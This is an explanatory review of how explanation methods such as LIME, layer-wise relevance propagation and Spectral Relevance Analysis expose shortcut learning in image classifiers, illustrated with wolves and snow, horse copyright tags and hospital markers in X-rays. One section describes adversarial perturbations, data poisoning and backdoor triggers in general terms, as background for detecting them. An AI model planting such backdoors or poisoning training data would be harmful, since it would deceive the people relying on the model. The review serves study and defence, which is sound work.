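# Using explanations to detect dataset bias and adversarial perturbations and to improve models

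## Dataset bias, adversarial perturbations and the kinds of explanation

Machine learning models learn a task from examples, without a programmer writing down the rules. An image classifier starts from thousands of labelled photographs and adjusts millions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels. Nobody decides which properties of the photographs it uses, and people can learn very little about them from looking at the parameters. Explanation methods are applied after training to find out which parts of an input, which concepts inside the model, or which training examples a prediction depends on, depending on the method. The field that develops them is called explainable AI, or XAI.

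Interest in explanation methods comes partly from two problems that a model can have despite a good test score. Dataset bias is a regularity in the training data that does not hold where people will use the model. In adversarial manipulation, someone deliberately alters an input, or some of the training examples, so that the model makes mistakes.

### Why a test set can miss a shortcut

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit the model's parameters to the training data, then use the validation data to compare versions of the model and choose settings such as how long to train. They use the test data only at the end, to estimate how well the finished model will do on new examples. The division is normally random, so all three parts follow the same distribution. Dividing the data protects well against memorisation, since a model that has only stored its training examples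 will do badly on new ones.

Randomly splitting a dataset into training, validation and test data does not protect against a cue that runs through the whole dataset. All three parts contain the cue, so a model that relies on it does well on each of them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses "shortcut" for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. The word also refers to the cue behind such a rule, which predicts the label in the training data but has no real link to the task.

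Their toy example is a network that tells stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network easily classified new images of the same kind, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to use position. At least three rules would have solved the original problem: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All of them give the right answer on similar images, so testing on more such images cannot show which rule the network learned. Shape is the intended rule only because people distinguish stars from moons that way, and nothing in the data indicates that preference.

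The same thing happens in practice. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. More scans from the same hospitals would not have fixed this, because they would have carried the same tokens.

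Researchers call a model that relies on a shortcut a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. One example in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) is a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

### A worked example

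Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images, half of cats and half of dogs, and most of the dog images have a watermark while most of the cat images do not. The images fall into four groups, one for each combination of class and presence or absence of the shortcut, which here is the watermark. One model uses only the watermark to classify the images, while another uses the animal and is right 90% of the time in every group.

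| | Images | Watermark model | Animal model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cats, no watermark | 490 | 490 right | 441 right |
| Cats, watermark | 10 | 0 right | 9 right |
| Dogs, no watermark | 10 | 0 right | 9 right |
| Dogs, watermark | 490 | 490 right | 441 right |
| Accuracy on similar test data | | 98% | 90% |
| Average group accuracy | | 50% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 90% |

Average group accuracy is the mean of the accuracies in the four groups. It equals ordinary accuracy on a balanced test set, which has the same number of images in each group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four. The watermark model leads by eight points in ordinary test accuracy, although it uses no features of the animals.

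In general, if the shortcut agrees with the label in a share *p* of the data, a model that uses only the shortcut has accuracy *p*, and a model that uses the real cue beats it only if its accuracy exceeds *p*. Here the animal model would need more than 98%. A developer who replaces the watermark model with the animal model will therefore report a drop in overall accuracy from 98% to 90%, even though the repair raises average group accuracy by 40 points and worst-group accuracy by 90.

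Delzer and Bender built almost exactly this situation. They trained a standard image network on pictures of a small red square whose brightness determined the class, and made the background's brightness agree with the class in 98% of cases. They used 800 pictures for training and 200 for validation. The network scored 97.5% on the validation data, with an average group accuracy of 49.7% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Those figures imply five mistakes, four of them on the only four pictures in which background and class disagreed. On a balanced test set of 1,600 pictures, the network scored 51.1%. Splitting the training data into groups would not have revealed the problem, because the network had memorised the few exceptions and classified every training picture correctly.

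Group accuracies also have a weakness because they rest on very few examples. With two validation pictures in each of the small groups, worst-group accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, unless a large group has the lowest accuracy. Delzer and Bender found such figures unreliable for choosing between models.

Larger datasets show the same gap. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly on water. An ordinarily trained network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group. They then tried group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the error in the worst group instead of the average error. They tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise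 blond hair and few of the blond people were men. Worst-group accuracy rose from 25.0% with ordinary training to 88.3% with group DRO. Both networks stopped training early, which turned out to matter a great deal. Average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.8%, so choosing a network by average accuracy alone would have favoured the one with much lower worst-group accuracy.

Such a drop is common but not inevitable. On Waterbirds with standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% without changing the average.

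However, somebody must already know what the shortcut is and which images contain it to compute a group accuracy or run group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues used prior knowledge to define their groups. If nobody has noticed the watermark, nobody can sort the images by it, and the 98% goes unquestioned. Explanations could supply this missing knowledge.

### Altered inputs and altered training data

Dataset bias usually arises by accident. Deliberate faults differ mainly in when the attacker acts. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks on a finished model from attacks on its training.

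An adversarial example belongs to the time of use. The model is already complete, and the attacker changes an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it. The change itself is the adversarial perturbation. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, gives the attacker's search as an optimisation problem, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

x′ = argmax L(θ; x, y), over all x within distance ε of the original input x₀

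Here *θ* is the model's parameters, *y* is the correct label, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker searches all inputs close to the original for the one on which the model does worst. When ε is small, a person may see no difference between x′ and x₀.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or modifies training examples and the model learns something false from them. Some attackers want to make the model worse in general, and others target a few chosen inputs. In a backdoor attack, which is more elaborate, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training examples. The finished model behaves normally until the trigger appears in an input, and then does what the attacker wants. A small square of white pixels can serve as the trigger for an image classifier. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor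 attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use, although an attacker who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor. They add that researchers have proposed every class of attack for text models too.

A backdoor is a shortcut that somebody planted by poisoning the training data so that a trigger predicts the label despite having no real link to the task. Test accuracy doesn't reveal it because the test data normally lack the trigger, unlike an accidental shortcut, which goes unnoticed because it is also present in the test data. The attacker wants the trigger to be rare in ordinary use, since a common one would spoil the model's normal performance and raise suspicion. An explanation would expose either kind of shortcut if it identified the cue behind a prediction, and some backdoor detection methods are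 based on this idea.

### Kinds of explanation

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes explanations of a network's processing, which address why a particular input led to a particular output, from explanations of its representations, which address what information the network contains. Feature attribution explains processing, and concept directions explain representations. Training data attribution fits neither category because it explains how the model came to behave as it does.

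Feature attribution gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. Drawn over an image, the scores form a heatmap. One simple method covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the output changes. Another, LIME, makes many small changes to the input and fits a linear model to the results, using that model's weights as the scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output backwards through the network to the pixels, so that the pixels' scores add up to the output. A heatmap explains only one prediction, so, as Delzer and Bender point out, it can look sensible for an image without the shortcut even when the model depends on the shortcut in other images. It also shows which parts of the image affected the prediction, which is of little use when two properties, such as the texture and the colour cast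 of a background, occupy the same pixels.

Each layer of the network turns an input into a long list of numbers, its activations. A concept direction is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a property people can name, such as "has a watermark". To find one, researchers usually collect images with and without the property, train a linear classifier to separate their activations, and take the vector perpendicular to the boundary. They then compute the gradient of the model's output, which shows how small changes in the activations would change that output. The dot product of this gradient and the concept vector measures how sensitive the prediction is to the concept. Both sets of images should come from the same class. In the cats-and-dogs data, watermarked images are nearly all dogs, so a direction computed from the whole collection would mix "watermark" with "dog".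 This method also requires someone to think of watermarks first, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need a concept chosen in advance. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few active features out of a large stock, and to rebuild the original activations from those few. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, and people can name them by looking at the inputs that activate them most.

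Training data attribution scores each training example by how much it contributed to a given behaviour. This contribution is naturally defined as the difference in behaviour between a model trained with the example and one trained without it. Retraining for every example in a large dataset would take too much compute, so practical methods estimate the difference. Many use gradients, which indicate how training on an example shifts the parameters and how that shift would change the behaviour. The estimates can be wrong, but researchers can test them directly with a retraining check, in which they remove or change the flagged examples, train again, and measure whether the behaviour changes.

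### The claim in early reviews

Early reviews of explainable AI included using explanations to help with both faults among the field's aims. Gilpin and colleagues wrote in 2018 that explanations are important to "identify potential bias/problems in the training data", among other things, but they did not mention correcting those problems in that sentence.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) gave three reasons for designing models with interpretability in mind. Interpretability helps ensure impartial decisions because it can be used "to detect, and consequently, correct from bias in the training dataset". It makes models more robust by "highlighting potential adversarial perturbations that could change the prediction". It also provides assurance that only meaningful variables drive the output. The review appeared in a journal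 in June 2020 and has 9,856 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications.

Neither statement comes with a citation or a measurement. Later, under fairness, the review names "highlighting bias in the data a model was exposed to" as an objective of XAI and gives two references. A survey can reasonably list objectives, and it would be unfair to read the list as a report of results.

Correcting a bias is also a separate step from detecting it, which the word "Consequently" obscures. A developer who learns that a classifier relies on a watermark still has to decide whether to delete images, paint out the watermark, collect more exceptions to the pattern or change the model, and any of these may fail or push the model onto another shortcut. The sentence about perturbations most naturally describes finding a model's weak points before an attack. Recognising an altered input when it arrives,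 or a poisoned example in a dataset, is a different task that needs its own evidence.

Gilpin and colleagues complained early on that explanations were neither standardised nor systematically assessed. Cresswell notes that an explanation can fail to reveal a model's reliance on a sensitive attribute such as race or gender, and so hide discrimination that an audit should have found.

As a claim about results, the early aim has three steps: detection, correction and measurement. An explanation first has to show someone that the model relies on a shortcut, or that somebody has tampered with an input or a training example. Someone then has to act on it by changing the data, the model or the training, or by rejecting the suspect input. Finally, the action has to improve a measurement that the fault cannot distort. For a shortcut, that means accuracy by group or on balanced data; for a suspect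 training example, a retraining check; for an altered input, the share of attacks caught compared with the share of unaltered inputs wrongly rejected. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. A team can publish a striking heatmap and never attempt a repair, or attempt one and report a higher test score while accuracy on the worst group stays at zero.

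## Finding biased training data by clustering heatmaps

Researchers first looked for shortcuts by explaining one prediction at a time and checking whether people noticed anything wrong. The best-known experiment of this kind is in the paper that introduced LIME.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

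They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

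| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but there was no comparison group, and some students may have worked out the answer just by looking a second time. The two mistakes also helped students find the answer, since 12 had mentioned snow before they saw any explanation. In a real test set that shares the shortcut, mistakes that reveal it would be much rarer than two in ten.

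*LIMEtree* (2020) criticises the explanation because LIME hid patches of the photograph by filling each with its average colour. The average colour of snow is an off-white that still looks like snow, so hiding it this way may hardly change the model's output. The score therefore depends on the fill colour as well as on the model. *LIMEtree* also tries black patches and questions whether snow mattered in the husky photograph as much as Ribeiro and colleagues suggested. The 60 extra photographs that Ribeiro and colleagues used are still good evidence that the classifier relied on snow, but developers who have only the explanation have weaker evidence.

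Ribeiro and colleagues also tested explanations on text, where words can be deleted. Their classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, an old collection of online discussions whose headers and author names reveal the subject. It scored 94.0% on the test data but 57.3% on 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects. A second version, trained after many of the misleading words were removed, scored 88.6% on the test data and 69.0% on the web pages. Choosing by test accuracy would therefore mean picking the worse classifier. Most crowd workers who compared explanations of the two picked the better one, although they knew nothing about machine learning.

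### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids the problem of fill colours because it doesn't hide anything. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. At each layer on the way back from the output, a neuron divides its score, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

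R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here *R_j* is the relevance of neuron *j*, and *z_ij* is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j*, usually the activation of *i* multiplied by the weight of the connection. The sum over *k* covers all neurons that feed into *j*.

For example, a tiny network could score images for "horse" using two inputs, a copyright tag and the animal, with two neurons between the inputs and the output. Both inputs have the value 1.

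| | From the tag | From the animal | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Neuron B | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The output is 2A + B = 10. Going backwards, A receives a relevance of 8 and B receives 2, because those are the amounts they contributed to the output. The tag supplied three quarters of A and half of B, so it receives 6 + 1 = 7. The horse receives the remaining 2 + 1 = 3. The two scores add up to the output of 10, and this conservation property holds at every layer. In a heatmap of this image, the tag would be more than twice as bright as the horse.

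Deleting the tag from the image lowers this network's output from 10 to 3, a drop equal to the tag's relevance. The match is exact only because the toy network just multiplies and adds. In real networks, neurons switch off below a threshold, so deleting part of an image can change the output by more or less than that part's relevance. Real networks also have negative contributions, which can nearly cancel the positive ones and leave a denominator close to zero. Some versions of the rule add a small number to the denominator, while others distribute positive and negative contributions separately, so the heatmap depends somewhat on the version. For both reasons, it is best to treat a heatmap as a hypothesis and test it by editing the image.

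### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Checking heatmaps one by one takes too long. If a shortcut appears in 20% of a class's images, a developer who checks ten random heatmaps has about an 11% chance of missing it. If it appears in 1%, the developer must check about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and must then recognise it as a pattern.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which groups the heatmaps automatically so that a person only has to look at the groups. The paper's appendix gives the details:

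1. Choose a class and compute an LRP heatmap for each of its images.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a 20 × 20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell. This speeds up the analysis and makes it more robust. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. Build a similarity graph. Each heatmap is a point, and two points are linked if either is among the *k* nearest neighbours of the other. For *n* images, *k* is log *n*. The matrix *W* has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere.
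4. Compute the graph Laplacian, *L = D − W*, where *D* is a diagonal matrix with each point's number of links. (The team used a normalised version, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.)
5. Find the eigenvectors of *L* with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a list with one number per heatmap that *L* only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor.
6. Use these numbers as coordinates for the heatmaps and group them with an ordinary clustering algorithm.
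7. Show the clusters to a person, who decides whether each one reflects a sensible way to recognise the class.

For the Laplacian *L* and any list *v* with one number per heatmap, the product *vᵀLv* equals the sum of (*v_i − v_j*)² over all linked pairs. A list with a small eigenvalue therefore hardly changes from one linked heatmap to the next. A list that gives every heatmap the same number always has eigenvalue zero. Any other list with an eigenvalue near zero has to change somewhere, and it can keep the sum small only by changing where there are few links, which is at the border between two clusters.

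Suppose there are five heatmaps, three with a bright corner and two with a bright centre, and that links exist only within each kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros correspond to the two separate clusters. Real clusters are rarely this separate. If one link is added between a corner heatmap and a centre heatmap, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Only one is exactly zero, but the clear jump after the second, called an eigengap, still suggests two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.52 is positive for the three corner heatmaps and negative for the two centre ones.

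The calculation does not distinguish shortcuts from legitimate cues. Heatmaps that highlight horses and riders form a cluster just as heatmaps that highlight a tag do. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (2026) describes tools that run the steps and display the results, and uses them to repeat the horse analysis below, but a person still inspects the clusters.

### What the horse photographs contained

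Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. They compared a Fisher vector classifier with a deep neural network. The Fisher vector classifier, an older design, summarises the edge patterns in different regions of an image and passes the summaries to a linear model. The network had first been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images of a class above the rest, and the two scored almost the same on horses, with 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network.

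SpRAy found four clusters in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps of horse images, but only one in the network's. In one of the four, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on the wooden hurdles of riding competitions. The other two centred on a copyright tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. The tag came from a single online collection of horse pictures and appeared in about a fifth of the horse images in both the training and test data. The photographs themselves formed only one cluster, so clustering the raw images would not have exposed the tag.

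The team then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output stayed virtually the same. When the team pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture a horse. A comparison across the test set was consistent with these single-image results. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged images than in untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network.

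The same comparison was misleading for hurdles. Both classifiers did better on images with hurdles, which suggests that both relied on them, but the network's heatmaps showed relevance on the horses, photographed from the front in mid-jump. Here the heatmaps could separate the hurdles from what tended to appear with them, which sorting test images by a feature cannot do.

However, the team had already found the tag by looking through heatmaps by hand. SpRAy's stronger result was a cluster of aeroplane images with relevance on the padding at the top and bottom, which the team had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square inputs, so the developers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edges. Aeroplane photographs mostly have sky at the top and bottom, so the padding became smooth blue strips.

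They tested this too, by changing the padding. Random noise lowered the network's aeroplane score the most and sky blue lowered it the least. On images with no aeroplane, sky-blue padding raised the score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. Most of the network's relevance for aeroplanes lay on the aeroplanes themselves, so it did not depend mainly on the strips. Even so, the developers' preprocessing had created a shortcut that was not in the original photographs.

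The eigenvalues can also show which classes to inspect first. When the team ranked the classes by their second-smallest eigenvalue for the Fisher vector classifier, horses came first and boats second, with a noticeable gap before the next class. The boat heatmaps showed that the classifier relied on water, and that the boats themselves lowered the "boat" score where they blocked the view of the water.

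### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

Medical classifiers have had the same fault as the horse classifier, and their errors can do more harm. The pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

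AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than one without, so guessing gives 0.5. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients only by their hospital gave 0.861 on the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai test data. When tested on each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the same model reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

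To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how they split the cases between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in the data | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mount Sinai 5%, NIH 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
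| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai 0.1%, NIH 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on the usual kind of test. At Indiana, it did worse with every uneven split than with an even one. Only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the figures there are imprecise, but the direction is clear.

The heatmaps in this study explain a separate network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify which hospital an image came from. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Some heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Painting over the tokens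 would therefore have left most of the information about the hospital in the images.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied a more extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Developers of COVID-19 classifiers had often taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. When DeGrave and colleagues trained networks this way, the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks trained on positive and negative images from a single region of Spain also did much worse on images from elsewhere.

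Their heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the left and right markers, arrows added for publication, or the edges of the image. The researchers tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. They then swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect.

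DeGrave and colleagues warn that good results at a new hospital don't rule out shortcuts. A network can recognise a patient's sex, or the direction of the X-ray beam, at almost any hospital. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both the training data and the new hospital's data, a network that relies on it can also do well on the external test. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

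### Models trained without labels

Many recent systems start from a model trained on unlabelled data, which other developers then adapt to their own tasks. Even without labels, the model can build its internal representation around irrelevant features. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann and colleagues used explanation methods based on LRP and found that such effects were widespread. These effects matter more than a fault in a single classifier because every system built on the representation may inherit them.

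Earlier evidence came from anomaly detection, in which a model learns what normal images look like and flags unusual ones. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared heatmaps with human markings of the pixels that made each image abnormal. Every model in the study was sometimes right for the wrong reason, and the wrong reasons differed from model to model. Combining the models reduced the problem.

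### Where clustering fails

SpRAy worked well on the copyright tag because the tag is small, lies away from the horse, is either present or absent, and appears in many of the images. It does less well on shortcuts that lack these properties.

A shortcut that covers the object, or the whole image, leaves no distinctive bright spot in a heatmap. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (2025) describes clustering input heatmaps as limited to well-localised biases. The hospital cues in the X-rays, for instance, were spread over most of the image. One remedy is to cluster the relevance scores from a deeper layer of the network. Delzer and Bender explain that different concepts tend to occupy different channels there, even if they share the same pixels. People can't read those scores as pictures, so they have to work out what a cluster means from the images in it.

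Other shortcuts vary by degree. Delzer and Bender added a watermark to every image in a set of celebrity faces and usually made it bolder when the person was smiling. The heatmaps highlighted the watermark in both classes, as evidence for a smile when it was bold and against one when it was faint. No particular level of boldness separates images with the shortcut from images without it, so any division into two groups is arbitrary.

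Sharpness and contrast present both difficulties. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, without using heatmaps. The method is to train networks to respond to one chosen property, such as sharpness, and check whether they can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones. This works for cues spread over the whole image, but someone must first think of the property to test.

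Rare cases are hard to separate because of how the graph is built. Suppose a class has 100 images and the shortcut is missing from only two. With natural logarithms, *k* is about 5. The graph links each of those two images to five neighbours, at least four of which contain the shortcut, so the two can't form their own cluster. Delzer and Bender report that SpRAy struggled with severe imbalance and with complex features, which limits its use for sorting images into groups before a repair.

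SpRAy can also miss a shortcut because it is too common. It separates images that the model handles differently, so if the model uses the same shortcut for every image in a class, the heatmaps form a single cluster with no eigengap. This could happen with the COVID-19 data, where every positive image came from the same source. The eigenvalues would not indicate a problem, so someone would have to look at typical heatmaps from the cluster and notice that the model was using the wrong features.

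### Naming the cue in words

Even when a cluster is clean, a person still has to guess what its images have in common. Recent methods try to describe the cue in words. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) starts with a list of candidate phrases that language models write from the class name and the image. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, to find the direction in the classifier's activations that corresponds to each phrase. It then calculates how quickly the class score rises along each direction and keeps the phrases with the steepest rise. The calculation is the same dot product that measures sensitivity to a concept direction, but here the direction comes from a phrase, so nobody has to collect example images.

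For a photograph of a brambling, a small finch, two earlier methods produced phrases such as "birdseed" and "feeding on ground". The seeds were in the picture, but these phrases would fit many birds. The new method produced "orange mottled plumage", which is distinctive of the species. On a standard image network, moving the activations towards the top phrase lowered the class score in 3.6% of cases, compared with 25.4% and 39.0% for the earlier methods. This test is tilted towards the new method, which chooses its phrases by the same quantity that the test measures. The method can only choose from the candidate phrases it receives, so if no language model produces one about the copyright tag, the explanation won't include it.

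## Whether explanations reveal a bias nobody suspected

Most of the shortcuts discussed so far were known in advance or easy to see, like the snow behind the wolves and the copyright tag on the horses. The padding on the aeroplane photographs was a surprise, but one example doesn't show how often explanations reveal something unexpected.

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a cue in the data predicts the label, whether the model uses that cue, and whether a person would notice from the explanations that it does. For example, a watermark can appear on most dog pictures without affecting a model that has learned to recognise dogs, and even when a model does depend on the watermark, people may not spot it in the heatmaps. Counting examples shows whether the cue predicts the label, and changing the cue while watching the output shows whether the model uses it. Testing whether people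 would notice requires a study of participants who don't know what to look for.

### Which faults heatmaps expose

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether feature attributions exposed four faults they had introduced into image classifiers: a background shortcut, wrong training labels, reset weights, and inputs unlike anything in the training data.

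To create the shortcut, they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. The team then tested 15 attribution methods, and most of the heatmaps pointed to the background. They compared each method's heatmaps with an ideal heatmap that put all the relevance on the background, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a looser ideal, which took into account how each method explained the background alone.

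The heatmaps did worse on the other faults. The team flipped 10% of the training labels and compared each mislabelled picture's heatmap with one from a model that had learned the correct label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, too high for a heatmap to reveal the wrong label. Some methods, including some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, produced almost the same heatmaps after the team reset the network's upper layers to random values, so their heatmaps can't reveal a fault in those layers. When a model was given an unfamiliar kind of picture, its heatmaps often looked much like those from a model trained on that kind.

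The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model. With three attribution methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model and 2, 2 and 3 for one with a background shortcut. Most participants noticed that the shortcut model's heatmaps highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected the models with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. A shortcut model predicts the right breed on images where the shortcut works, so those predictions don't reveal the fault. Adebayo and colleagues add that people might rely less on predictions in a less familiar task.

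### Known and unknown cues

A later study by several of the same researchers, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), tested what happens when the user doesn't know the cue. It used X-rays of children's hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The hand task was to sort patients into five age categories by bone development. The team added one of three artificial cues to the real training images of a single class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, that class was "pre-puberty".

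Adding a cue to the data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, so they measured its use directly before looking at any explanations. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model had not put in the class associated with it. They then added the cue and measured the share of images that moved to that class. This share is the spurious score. They called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

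The study tested three kinds of explanation. The heatmaps came from plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The concept explanations came from TCAV, which is based on concept directions, and the training data attributions came from influence functions, a gradient-based estimate.

The comparisons cover three situations. Users who know the cue can generate a heatmap for an image that contains it and check whether the heatmap highlights the cue. Users who don't know the cue may only have images without it, so the team also compared the two models' heatmaps on ordinary images. If these heatmaps are very similar, a user has little chance of noticing a problem. Finally, the team compared the two models' heatmaps on images containing the cue. High similarity here suggests a risk of false alarms, because the normal model's heatmap resembles that of a model that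 does use the cue.

The table gives average SSIM for the hand X-rays. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

| Heatmaps compared | Tag: three methods | Tag: Guided Backpropagation | Blur: three methods | Blur: Guided Backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious model and ideal heatmap, cue present | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
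| Spurious and normal models, cue absent | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| Spurious and normal models, cue present | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

Heatmaps could confirm a suspicion about the tag, with similar results for the stripes, but they did badly on the blur even when the cue was known. The size of this failure is uncertain because an appendix table, which uses an undefined measure of similarity to the ideal heatmap, gives much higher figures for the blur.

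The middle row is harder to interpret than the paper's conclusion suggests. On the paper's own scale, three of the four methods gave only weakly similar heatmaps for the two models, so the shortcut may have changed the explanations even for ordinary images. However, a real user has only one model and no normal version to compare it with. A slightly unusual heatmap of a hand without a tag wouldn't indicate that the problem is a tag.

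False alarms were a serious weakness. On the dog photographs, the normal model's heatmaps scored 0.73 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. The spurious model's heatmaps scored hardly any higher, at 0.71 to 0.88. A developer who saw a bright tag could therefore easily conclude that a model relied on it when it did not. DeGrave and colleagues avoided this risk by swapping the X-ray markers and measuring the change in the model's output.

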